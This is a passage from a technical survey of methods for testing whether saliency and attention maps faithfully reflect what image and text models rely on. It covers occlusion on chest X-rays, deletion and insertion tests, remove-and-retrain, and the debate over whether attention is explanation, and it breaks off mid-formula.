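MedFocus is a form of occlusion that uses parts of the body instead of small squares. It has a list of 11 regions, including each lung, the heart and the collarbones. To find them, it matches the X-ray with a normal one on which the regions are already marked, then refines their outlines with a segmentation model. It blacks out the box around each region in turn, and also around four pairs such as both lungs. If the model's original answer consists of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the score of region $c$ is

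$$\Delta_c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture and $\tilde{x}_c$ is the picture with the region blacked out. Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. MedFocus uses the region with the highest score as the map. If blacking out a single region never lowers the probability of the answer by more than a quarter, MedFocus highlights the whole picture.

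The 11 regions that MedFocus chooses from come from ImaGenome, the collection on which it does best. ImaGenome's annotations use the same regions, and 767 of its 804 direct-answer samples involve the lungs. On ImaGenome, MedFocus therefore selects from a short list that contains the right answer or much of it, while the other methods must build the region from pixels or patches. Its lead over occlusion is 32 percentage points on ImaGenome, 12 on PadChest-GR and only 1.2 on VinDr-CXR. This suggests that the shared regions account for much of the lead on ImaGenome. They can't account for all of it, since MedFocus also leads clearly on PadChest-GR, whose boxes come from a different source. A fixed box around both lungs would be a useful comparison, because MedFocus usually selects one or both.

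One control, which didn't use the experts' boxes, blacked out the region that MedFocus selected in a subset of the samples. This reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, while blacking out an area of the same size elsewhere reduced it only to 0.57. MedFocus selects the region with the largest effect, so some difference was bound to appear, but a gap this large makes it unlikely that the models were reacting only to the presence of a black box.

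With written reasoning, MedFocus scored 53.0% on ImaGenome, nearly the same as before, while Grad-CAM++ fell from 30.5% to 23.7%. MedFocus scored lower on the other two collections, averaging about 27% on PadChest-GR and 10% on VinDr-CXR across the six models, weighted by number of samples. For the smaller Gemma model on VinDr-CXR, the overlap was 4.9%. In examples with a small nodule or a piece of metal, MedFocus highlighted large parts of the chest because its list has no smaller region.

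The averages also depend on which samples passed the filters. The two MedGemma models supply 505 of the 804 direct-answer samples from ImaGenome, and MedFocus does best on these two models. If each of the six models counted equally, MedFocus's average overlap would be 49.9% instead of 54.3%. The filters also favour large findings. Questions whose annotations span more than two regions made up 28% of the ImaGenome questions before filtering and 45% afterwards, probably because repainting a larger area is more likely to change the answer.

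More importantly, the filters keep only cases where the model is right and depends on the region that the experts marked. They remove cases where the model is wrong, or is right because of something else, and those are the cases where a doctor would most need a map. A low score on MedGround-Bench still counts against a method, since one that misses the evidence when the model and experts agree is unlikely to find it when they don't. A high score is weaker evidence that a method works, because a method that highlights familiar anatomy would score well even if it couldn't detect a model's reliance on a label in the corner of the X-ray.

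## What happens to the answer when the highlighted parts are removed?

Removal tests, the most common kind of perturbation test, remove parts of the input in the order the map ranks them. If the map is faithful, the model's output should fall quickly. These tests don't need expert boxes or planted evidence, and they work on any input, including one the model gets wrong.

### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

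Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the test for colour photographs. People often call it pixel flipping, after an earlier version that switched single pixels in black-and-white images. Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random colours, starting with the square that the map ranked highest. If $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ replacements and $L$ is the number of steps, the score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averaged over many pictures:

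$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

A larger area means a faster fall. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of each picture, in 5,040 pictures from each of three collections. LRP, which several of them had helped to develop, had the largest area on all three, ahead of deconvolution and the gradient. On one collection, the gradient did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues attribute this to that collection's pictures coming from a different source than the network's training data.

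Petsiuk and colleagues continue until nothing is left of the picture, and they measure the area under the curve instead. Let $u_q$ be the fraction $q$ of pixels that the map ranks highest, $l_q$ the fraction it ranks lowest, and $x \setminus S$ the picture with the pixels in $S$ replaced. Averaged over a set $Q$ of fractions, the two scores are

$$\text{Deletion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} f(x \setminus u_q), \qquad \text{Insertion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} f(x \setminus l_q)$$

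A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Suppose a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "boat", and we cut the picture into four equal regions: hull, sail, water and sky. One map ranks them in that order. As the regions disappear, the probability goes from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{0.9}{2} + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + \tfrac{0.1}{2}\right) = 0.375$$

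Another map ranks the sky first, then the water, the hull and the sail. Removing them in that order lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.85, 0.8, 0.4 and then 0.1, and the area under the curve is 0.6375. By the deletion score, the map that starts with the hull is more faithful. The score depends only on the order, so a map that gave the hull 90% of the credit would score the same as one that gave it 30%, if both ranked the parts the same way.

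Insertion starts from an empty picture and adds the regions in the map's order. With the same fill, it is the same as deletion in reverse order. For example, two steps of insertion with the hull-first map and two steps of deletion with the sky-first map produce the same picture, which shows only the hull and sail. Petsiuk and colleagues used a different fill for each test. They deleted pixels by setting them to a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred patch contained. They started insertion from a heavily blurred picture, which makes false evidence such as the balloon less likely.

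### What a good score establishes

If the output falls only because evidence is missing, the early steps of deletion test whether the top regions are necessary, and the early steps of insertion test whether they are sufficient. For example, two classifiers might be given a picture of two boats, water and sky, and use only the boats. One outputs 1 for "boat" if at least one boat is visible, and the other outputs 1 for "regatta" only if both are. The table compares a map that ranks both boats first with a map that ranks one boat first and the other last.

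| Map | "Boat": deletion | "Boat": insertion | "Regatta": deletion | "Regatta": insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both boats first | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| One boat first, the other last | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

Both maps get the same insertion score for "boat", although one of them ranks a boat below the sky. They also get the same deletion score for "regatta". A good deletion score shows that the answer depends on something in the top regions, but the map may omit other evidence that works only in combination with them. A good insertion score shows that the top regions are enough to produce the answer, but the map may omit an alternative that would also have been enough. Detecting both kinds of omission requires both scores.

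### The same tests for words

For text, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two similar scores. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation selects from a text $x$, and $m(x)_j$ the model's probability for the class $j$ that it predicted:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Suppose a model is 95% confident that a film review is positive. Its confidence falls to 55% without the words "engrossing" and "never boring", and to 90% with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the selected words are removed, which is 0.40 here. It should be high, because it measures how necessary the words are. Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the selected words remain, which is 0.05 here. Confusingly, given its name, it should be low.

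For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. These are some of their results for networks built on BERT:

| Order of words | Film reviews: compr. | Film reviews: suff. | Fact checking: compr. | Fact checking: suff. | Sentence pairs: compr. | Sentence pairs: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
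| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME does best in every column, partly because it works by deleting words and recording the output, as the test does. On fact checking, randomly chosen words preserved the prediction slightly better than the words with the largest gradients, even though removing the random words changed the prediction less. A low sufficiency score therefore means little without a random order to compare it with.

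### Damaged pictures and retrained networks

As Sundararajan and colleagues suspected, the output can also fall because damaged pictures are unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, so the original network had failed mainly because the pictures were unfamiliar.

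Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), includes this step. It ranks the pixels of every training and test picture with the method under test, replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trains five networks from scratch at each level. If the map is good, the networks' accuracy should drop a lot. Hooker and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping the top pixels and replacing the rest, where a good map should preserve accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the retrained networks on ImageNet, in percent.

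| Order of pixels | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 | 63.60 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 65.79 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 67.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 70.38 |
| Guided backprop | 70.38 | 71.03 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

VarGrad uses the variance of the gradient across noisy copies of the picture. In the removal column, VarGrad and the squared version of SmoothGrad do far better than the other methods, while the three ordinary methods do worse than a random order. Hooker and colleagues concluded that the ordinary methods are no better than guessing.

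The other column gives nearly the opposite ranking. Guided backprop comes first and VarGrad last, 10 points behind a random order. Hooker and colleagues paid less attention to this test because most of its results were close together, but guided backprop and VarGrad are almost 18 points apart.

The shape of the removed area probably explains much of the reversal. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove pixels scattered across the picture. A new network can learn to reconstruct an object when scattered pixels are missing, but not when the whole object is gone. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations did slightly better on ROAR than InputIBA, the method the paper proposed. The difference disappeared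 when the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry maps.

A more basic objection is that ROAR tests retrained models rather than the original. *GANMEX* (2020) argues that the accuracy of these retrained models indicates the key features of the dataset more than those of the original model. Hooker and colleagues argue, however, that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy does not drop, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information.

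There is a further possibility, which three inputs are enough to show. Let $z$ determine the label and let $\eta$ be unrelated noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = z + 2\eta, \qquad x_3 = \eta$$

A model that computes $x_1 - x_3$ recovers $z$ exactly. It depends on $x_3$, so a faithful map must mark $x_3$ as important, even though $x_3$ alone contains no information about the label. If we remove $x_3$ and retrain, the new model can compute $2x_1 - x_2$, which also equals $z$. Accuracy does not drop, so ROAR counts the faithful map's choice of $x_3$ as an error.

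Hooker and colleagues demonstrated their method, ROAR, which retrains the model after removing features, on generated data with 16 features. Only 4 features contained information about the label, and shared noise was added to all 16. They tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it fell only once the informative features began to be removed. They took this as support for ROAR. But a linear model fitted to such data will generally use the uninformative features to subtract the noise, so the early fall at least partly reflected what the original model used. ROAR is a good test of where a dataset contains information that a network can learn, but a weaker test of what a particular network used.

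### Holes that reveal the class

If a map closely follows the outline of a boat, removing the highest-ranked pixels leaves a boat-shaped hole, which a retrained network can learn to recognise. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, tested this by training a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without any of the picture's pixels. The masks contained almost as much information about the class as the masked pictures did. The results of a removal test can therefore depend heavily on the shape of the mask.

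This makes ROAR's comparison with a random order unfair. The shape of a mask from an attribution map may reveal the class, which keeps accuracy high and makes the map look worse, while a random mask has no such shape. The same effect would also help explain why the edge filter, which does not use the network, did worse than a random order.

Rong and colleagues reduce the leak by changing the fill. A constant colour makes it obvious which pixels are missing. Their method, noisy linear imputation, instead estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and adds a little noise, so the edge of the hole is harder to find. They use this fill in ROAD (remove and debias), a test that needs no retraining. The fill deals with the leak but not with every effect of shape, since *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the preference for blurry maps in ROAD as well.

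### The fill and the order

Even without retraining, the choice of fill affects how much information disappears. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares eight ways of colouring the hidden segments of a picture. Painting each segment in its own average colour hid less from the model than painting them all one colour, whichever colour was used. The difference grew as the segments became smaller, because a small segment is often nearly one colour already. Isolated pixels of a very different colour cause the opposite problem, because they can themselves lower the model's score. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) repeated pixel flipping with zeros and with random noise, and attributes the falling scores partly to such pixels and only partly to lost information.

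Tomsett and colleagues (2019) measured how well different versions of the test agree in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. For each of five kinds of map, they scored every picture with two versions and computed the rank correlation between the scores. Changing the fill from the average colour to random colours gave correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. Changing the order so that the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first gave correlations of 0.77 for SHAP, but only 0.16 for a variant of LRP called Deep Taylor and 0.11 for an edge detector. A map that seems faithful for a given picture in one version may therefore seem much less faithful in another.

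The choice of fill can also reverse the ranking of two methods. With insertion from a blurred picture, Petsiuk and colleagues measured 0.727 for RISE and 0.677 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, used a constant fill and measured 0.480 for RISE and 0.563 for Grad-CAM. The order also changed on VGG-16. The experiments differed in other ways, so the fill may not be the only cause.

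Among the standard methods that Zhang and McMillan tested on the ResNet-50, integrated gradients had the best deletion score, 0.065, and the worst insertion score, 0.154. Removing its top pixels therefore destroys the prediction quickly, but those pixels cannot produce the prediction by themselves. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that filled the removed pixels by inpainting, found that the output fell fastest at first for integrated gradients and then stopped falling. The review compares the early drop to an adversarial example, a small change to a picture that misleads a network without removing the object. If the comparison is right, the good deletion score partly reflects how easily the network is disturbed.

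*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers a general explanation: sharp maps do well on deletion, while spread-out maps do well on insertion because they add more useful secondary detail early on. It recommends deletion because the first steps stay close to the real picture. This is a good reason to trust the start of the deletion curve more than the rest, but deletion does not test whether the highlighted parts are sufficient for the answer. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposes separating the test from the choice of fill. At the least, a claim that one method is more faithful than another should hold for several fills and for both orders.

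### How many words are left?

Removing words outright produces broken sentences, so Zhao and Shan introduced softer scores for language models in 2024. Their test keeps the embedding of word $i$ with a probability equal to its attribution score $s_i$, which lies between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets it to zero. It then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after, $p_v$ and $p'_v$, using the Hellinger distance:

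$$H = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \left(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\right)^2}$$

Let $H_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, $H_{\text{keep}}$ the distance when the test keeps words with probability $s_i$, and $H_{\text{drop}}$ the distance when it drops them with that probability. The scores for sufficiency and comprehensiveness are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{drop}}}{H_0}$$

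Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in the test. It keeps more of the text for maps with higher scores, because the expected number of words kept is the sum of the attribution scores. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and had a Soft-NS of 0.132. DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and the plain gradient kept 18 to 21 words and had values between 0.087 and 0.089. By this measure, random scores were more faithful than all the established methods in the comparison. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's new method, scored slightly higher, at 0.138, but it also kept 62 words.

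Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. For example, three words with scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 leave 1.1 words on average. With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the scores become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which leave 1.6 words on average. The ranking of the words stays the same. The corrected test varies $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and computes the area under each curve. At each point, every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

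After the correction, random scores came last for sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral, another language model, as they should in a sound test. But the real methods were hard to tell apart. On Llama, their average sufficiency over five datasets ranged from 0.459 to 0.505, compared with 0.427 for random scores. For comprehensiveness on Mistral, all the methods scored between 0.490 and 0.520, and random scores fell within that range at 0.499. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan are unsure whether the models need that much context or whether the methods rank the top words wrongly.

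Grad-ELLM combines gradients with the similarities between words that the model computes for attention. It had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama comes from one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. It scored 2.398 on BoolQ, while no method exceeded 0.82 on any of the other four datasets. Values above 1 are possible because a partly erased text can change the answer more than a fully erased one. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average on Llama would be 0.550, behind DeepLIFT, attention and a method that sets one word's representation to zero at a time. Huang and Chan also used the same scores to choose the number of layers for Grad-ELLM separately for each dataset and model. The ranking is therefore less convincing than the correction used to produce it.

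### The same answer by another route

Erasing a word also changes how the model distributes attention among the remaining words. Huang and Chan therefore repeated their tests with the attention weights fixed at their values for the complete text, and found no clear winner for comprehensiveness. This control addresses a gap in all the tests so far, which is that the model may reach the original answer through a different computation when the input is damaged. If it does, a high insertion score is weak evidence of how the model handled the intact input.

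Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting and set out to produce it. Their procedure, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), adjusts a nested series of masks to maximise the class score at each level of removal. On the ResNet-50, it reached an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best standard method. Its maps consisted of scattered fragments. When they applied the procedure to an all-black picture, it still produced the class they requested in 97.1% of cases. A black picture contains no evidence of any class, so the masks must have created the pattern that the network recognised.

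They also tested whether the high scores depended on the original computation. For each intact picture, they switched off channels in a late layer one by one, always choosing the channel whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with these channels off. If $A$ is the normal insertion score and $A_{-S}$ the score without the channels, the ratio is

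$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}$$

A ratio of 0.4 means that 40% of the score remains. A high ratio suggests that the network reaches its answer for the masked pictures through other channels. Switching off the same number of random channels left about 99.5% of the score, so the effect depends on which channels are off. The table gives the results for the ResNet-50. ClipGrad, Zhang and McMillan's remedy, blocks changes to the masks that would push the network's internal activations further from their values for the intact picture. The strict version blocks such changes in both directions, while the looser version only prevents inactive units from becoming active.

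| Method | Insertion | Deletion | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Extremal perturbations | 0.516 | 0.149 | 0.408 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, strict | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |
| EQO with ClipGrad, looser | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 |

The experiment proves that a map can have an excellent insertion score for the wrong reason. The standard methods all have much lower ratios, so the experiment does not show that this happens with ordinary maps. EQO also has the worst deletion score in the table. Its top pixels were sufficient for the answer but not especially necessary, so anyone who computed both scores would have had a warning without looking inside the network.

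The ratio is less useful on transformers, where Zhang and McMillan hid image patches instead of switching off channels. On DeiT, EQO had a ratio of 0.453, slightly lower than AttnLRP's 0.467, although EQO could produce the requested class from a black picture in 99.5% of cases. The patch version of the test therefore did not single out a method with a known fault. Zhang and McMillan add that their measures can rank methods but cannot certify one, because every masked picture changes the internal activations somewhat and there is no agreed limit on how much change is acceptable.

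Rerouting matters most for methods that search directly for a high removal score and for explainers trained to achieve one. Gu and colleagues' method, TRACE, samples groups of image regions, keeps the groups that best preserve the answer on their own, and samples more groups like them. In one example, starting a search from such a group raised the insertion score from 0.772 to 0.889. TRACE chooses among whole regions, 64 per picture in the image classification tests, so it is less able than EQO to produce a misleading pattern, but we can't rule one out from the insertion score alone.

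Gu and colleagues also used the selected regions to correct mistakes. In cases where a vision-language model had wrongly reported an object in a picture, they changed the picture once using TRACE's mask. This corrected the answer in 94.44% of cases for one model and 96.00% for another. Such corrections are useful however the model reaches its answer internally, and they are direct evidence that the wrong answer depended on the picture and not only on the wording of the question.

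## Do attention weights show which words a text model relied on?

Attention weights are the easiest map to obtain for a text model, because the model already computes them and they give every word a share of a fixed total. Researchers often drew a text classifier's weights as a heat map over the words and presented it, at least implicitly, as the reason for the prediction. In 2019 several teams tested this practice by changing the weights, removing them and comparing them with other maps. The debate that followed mostly concerned networks much simpler than today's language models.

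### A classifier with one attention layer

The typical network in the debate reads a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that goes through the words one at a time, once from each end. At each position $t$ it produces a vector $h_t$, called a hidden state, which combines what the network has read so far in each direction. An attention layer then scores the states, turns the scores into weights and averages the states:

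$$e_t = v^\top \tanh(W h_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp e_t}{\sum_k \exp e_k}, \qquad \hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $W$, $v$ and $\theta$ contain learned numbers, and $\tanh$ maps each value into the range from −1 to 1. The function $\sigma$ turns the final score into a probability, for instance that a film review is positive. If the task includes a question about the text, $e_t$ also depends on the question.

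The weight $\alpha_t$ applies to the state $h_t$, not to the word at position $t$. In "the film was a waste of time", the state at "the" can contain information about "waste", because the network's right-to-left pass reaches "waste" first. A heat map would still show the weight over "the". This mixing may be why attention largely missed the informative articles in the beer reviews of Zhou, Booth and colleagues.

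### Two conditions for an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should correlate with other measures of each word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. If the prediction stays the same, a heat map of the changed weights would be an equally plausible explanation. The attention weights in their BiLSTM networks did not consistently meet either condition.

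To test the correlation, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out, the form of occlusion that removes one word at a time. They compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. A $\tau$ of 0.37 means that two rankings agree on the order of about 69% of word pairs. The table gives average values for several datasets. For those with two classes, it covers only the class coded as positive.

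| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, no mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Business or world news | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in hospital notes | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
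| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The last column comes from networks that process each word separately before the attention layer, so no state contains information about another word. The correlation is much higher there. Some correlation is guaranteed, because Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients. When states don't mix information between words, a word's gradient is then its attention weight multiplied by another factor. The weight appears in the gradient because, in these networks, it controls how much the word can affect the output. In the BiLSTM, a word can also affect the output through its neighbours' states, and the weight at its own position does not measure that influence.

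Jain and Wallace acknowledged that many irrelevant words ranked in random order could lower $\tau$. But this noise should also lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out. That correlation was on average more than 0.2 higher than the one between attention and leave-one-out, except on a dataset of sentence pairs. Researchers also dispute whether agreement with gradients is a fair standard.

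### Different weights, same output

To test the other condition, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of a trained network and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had originally received most of the attention. In one negative film review, the largest weight was on "waste", and shuffling changed the predicted probability by a median of 0.006.

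They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the output nearly the same. With $\hat\alpha$ for the original weights and $\hat y$ for the original output, a simplified form of the search is

$$\max_{\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\alpha), \hat y\big) \le \epsilon$$

With two classes, TVD, the total variation distance, is the change in predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two sets of weights are. It ranges from 0 for identical weights to about 0.69 for weights that fall on entirely different words. The tolerance $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights close to the maximum distance from the original ones. In the review above, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the predicted probability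 of a positive review stayed at 0.01.

The main exception was diabetes. When the network reported the disease from a hospital note, changing the attention weights usually changed the output. Jain and Wallace suggest this is because a few words strongly indicate diabetes.

The search succeeds so often because the final score is a weighted average of one number per state, $s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$, and different weights can give the same average. Suppose a text has three words with $s = (4, 2, 0)$, and the original network puts all the weight on the middle word. The average is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Putting half the weight on each of the outer words gives the same average and probability, but the original network still got its score from the middle state. Finding other weights with the same output therefore does not prove that the original weights were inaccurate for this step.

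The numbers could also be $s = (2, 2, 2)$, because the encoder has spread the same information over every state. Any attention weights then give the same output, so a heat map of them doesn't explain it. Random shuffling gives better evidence of this situation than a directed search, because random weights would rarely produce the same average by chance. However, both experiments measured changes in probability, which responds little to changes in the score when the network is nearly certain. If the original probability is 0.01, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any score below about −3.9, so a large change in the score can count as no change.

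### Removing weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a more lenient standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the states correctly, regardless of which words the states represent. To remove a state, they set its weight to zero, scaled up the other weights to sum to one, and reran the final classification layer.

Their main networks first combine the words of each sentence and then use attention over the sentences. The table shows the percentage of test texts whose predicted class changed when either the sentence with the highest weight or another sentence chosen at random was removed. Each dataset has five or ten classes.

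| Dataset | Average number of sentences | Highest weight removed | Random sentence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 6.2 | 9.2 | 1.8 |
| IMDB | 16.2 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | 4.3 | 10.3 | 5.4 |
| Yelp | 7.0 | 10.4 | 3.4 |

The highest weight clearly carries some information, since removing the sentence that had it changed the decision two to five times as often as removing a random sentence. But in at least 85% of texts, removing that sentence left the decision unchanged. Serrano and Smith found this surprising for such short texts, and suggest that several sentences may each be enough to reveal the topic. If so, the top sentence can be sufficient evidence without being necessary, and the low rate of changed decisions does not by itself show that the weights rank the sentences wrongly.

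They therefore removed states one at a time until the decision changed, and compared four orders of removal: by attention weight, at random, by the gradient of the output with respect to each attention weight, and by that gradient multiplied by the weight. A good order should need few removals. The attention order usually needed fewer than the random order. But in all 16 networks with an encoder, the texts where the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order outnumbered those where it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of these networks, the gradient order needed fewer removals in more than half of all texts. Redundancy cannot explain this result, because all four orders were tested on the same redundant texts.

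The encoder also made a large difference. In networks that apply attention directly to words and use a recurrent encoder, the decision often didn't change until most of the states were removed. It changed much sooner when the encoder mixed only nearby words, and sooner still without an encoder. In networks without an encoder, attention weights ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better. This is good evidence that mixing is much of the reason attention weights rank words poorly in other networks. Even without an encoder, the product of gradient and weight often ranked words better than either alone.

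### Could a trained network have used the other weights?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for different weights. In a trained network, a component computes the attention weights from the hidden states, and it learned to do so together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace bypassed this component and searched for new weights separately for each text. They did not show that any single trained model would produce those weights across a whole dataset, so Wiegreffe and Pinter did not consider the new weights a rival explanation. They added that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction even if others exist.

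"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes four tests. One retrains the model with equal attention weights to check whether the task needs attention at all. For news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The paper therefore drops both news datasets, since experiments on a task that does not need attention cannot show whether attention explains anything.

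Another test measured how much attention weights normally vary by training the same network eight times from different random starting points. The weights stayed similar between runs for short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), but differed considerably for hospital notes on patients without diabetes. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less remarkable.

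The third test gives a network's attention weights to a much simpler model, which processes each word separately and must use those weights. If the weights mark informative words, they should help the simpler model. The table gives F1 scores for both kinds of model.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, its own weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
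| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple model, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, weights from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, weights from a trained rival | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights helped the simple model more than the weights it learned by itself, so they are not arbitrary. The "trained rival" in the last row comes from the fourth test, which looks for a complete network that predicts like the original but attends to other words. For each text, training minimises

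$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $b$ is the original network, $a$ is the rival, KL is another measure of the distance between two sets of weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training rewards different attention.

On IMDB, one such rival model had an F1 score of 0.906 and an average change in output of only 0.014, even though its attention had an average JSD of 0.405 from the original. Stronger pressure to differ raised the distance to 0.615, near the maximum, and F1 was still 0.905. On the diabetes notes, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690 at a similar distance. For the same change in output, the rivals' weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found one text at a time, so the earlier experiments exaggerated how freely attention can change. The problem is still real, and Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that their results should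 worry anyone who wants a single faithful account from attention.

The rivals' weights did little to help the simple model on three of the four datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as a sign that the original weights capture something meaningful about the words. That seems right, but the result is weaker evidence about what either BiLSTM used. The rival's encoder may have learned to move information about "waste" into the state at "was". The weight on "was" would then correctly describe the rival's attention step but be useless to a model that receives only the word "was".

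*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, a 2022 follow-up, describes an attempt to train the rivals for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attempt did not produce clearly different attention. Attention may be harder to replace when a model has to match two texts. Still, Pruthi and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model can be trained to place little attention on words it relies on.

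### The size of the vector

Even within one attention step, the weight is only half of the calculation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of an attention head in a Transformer as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

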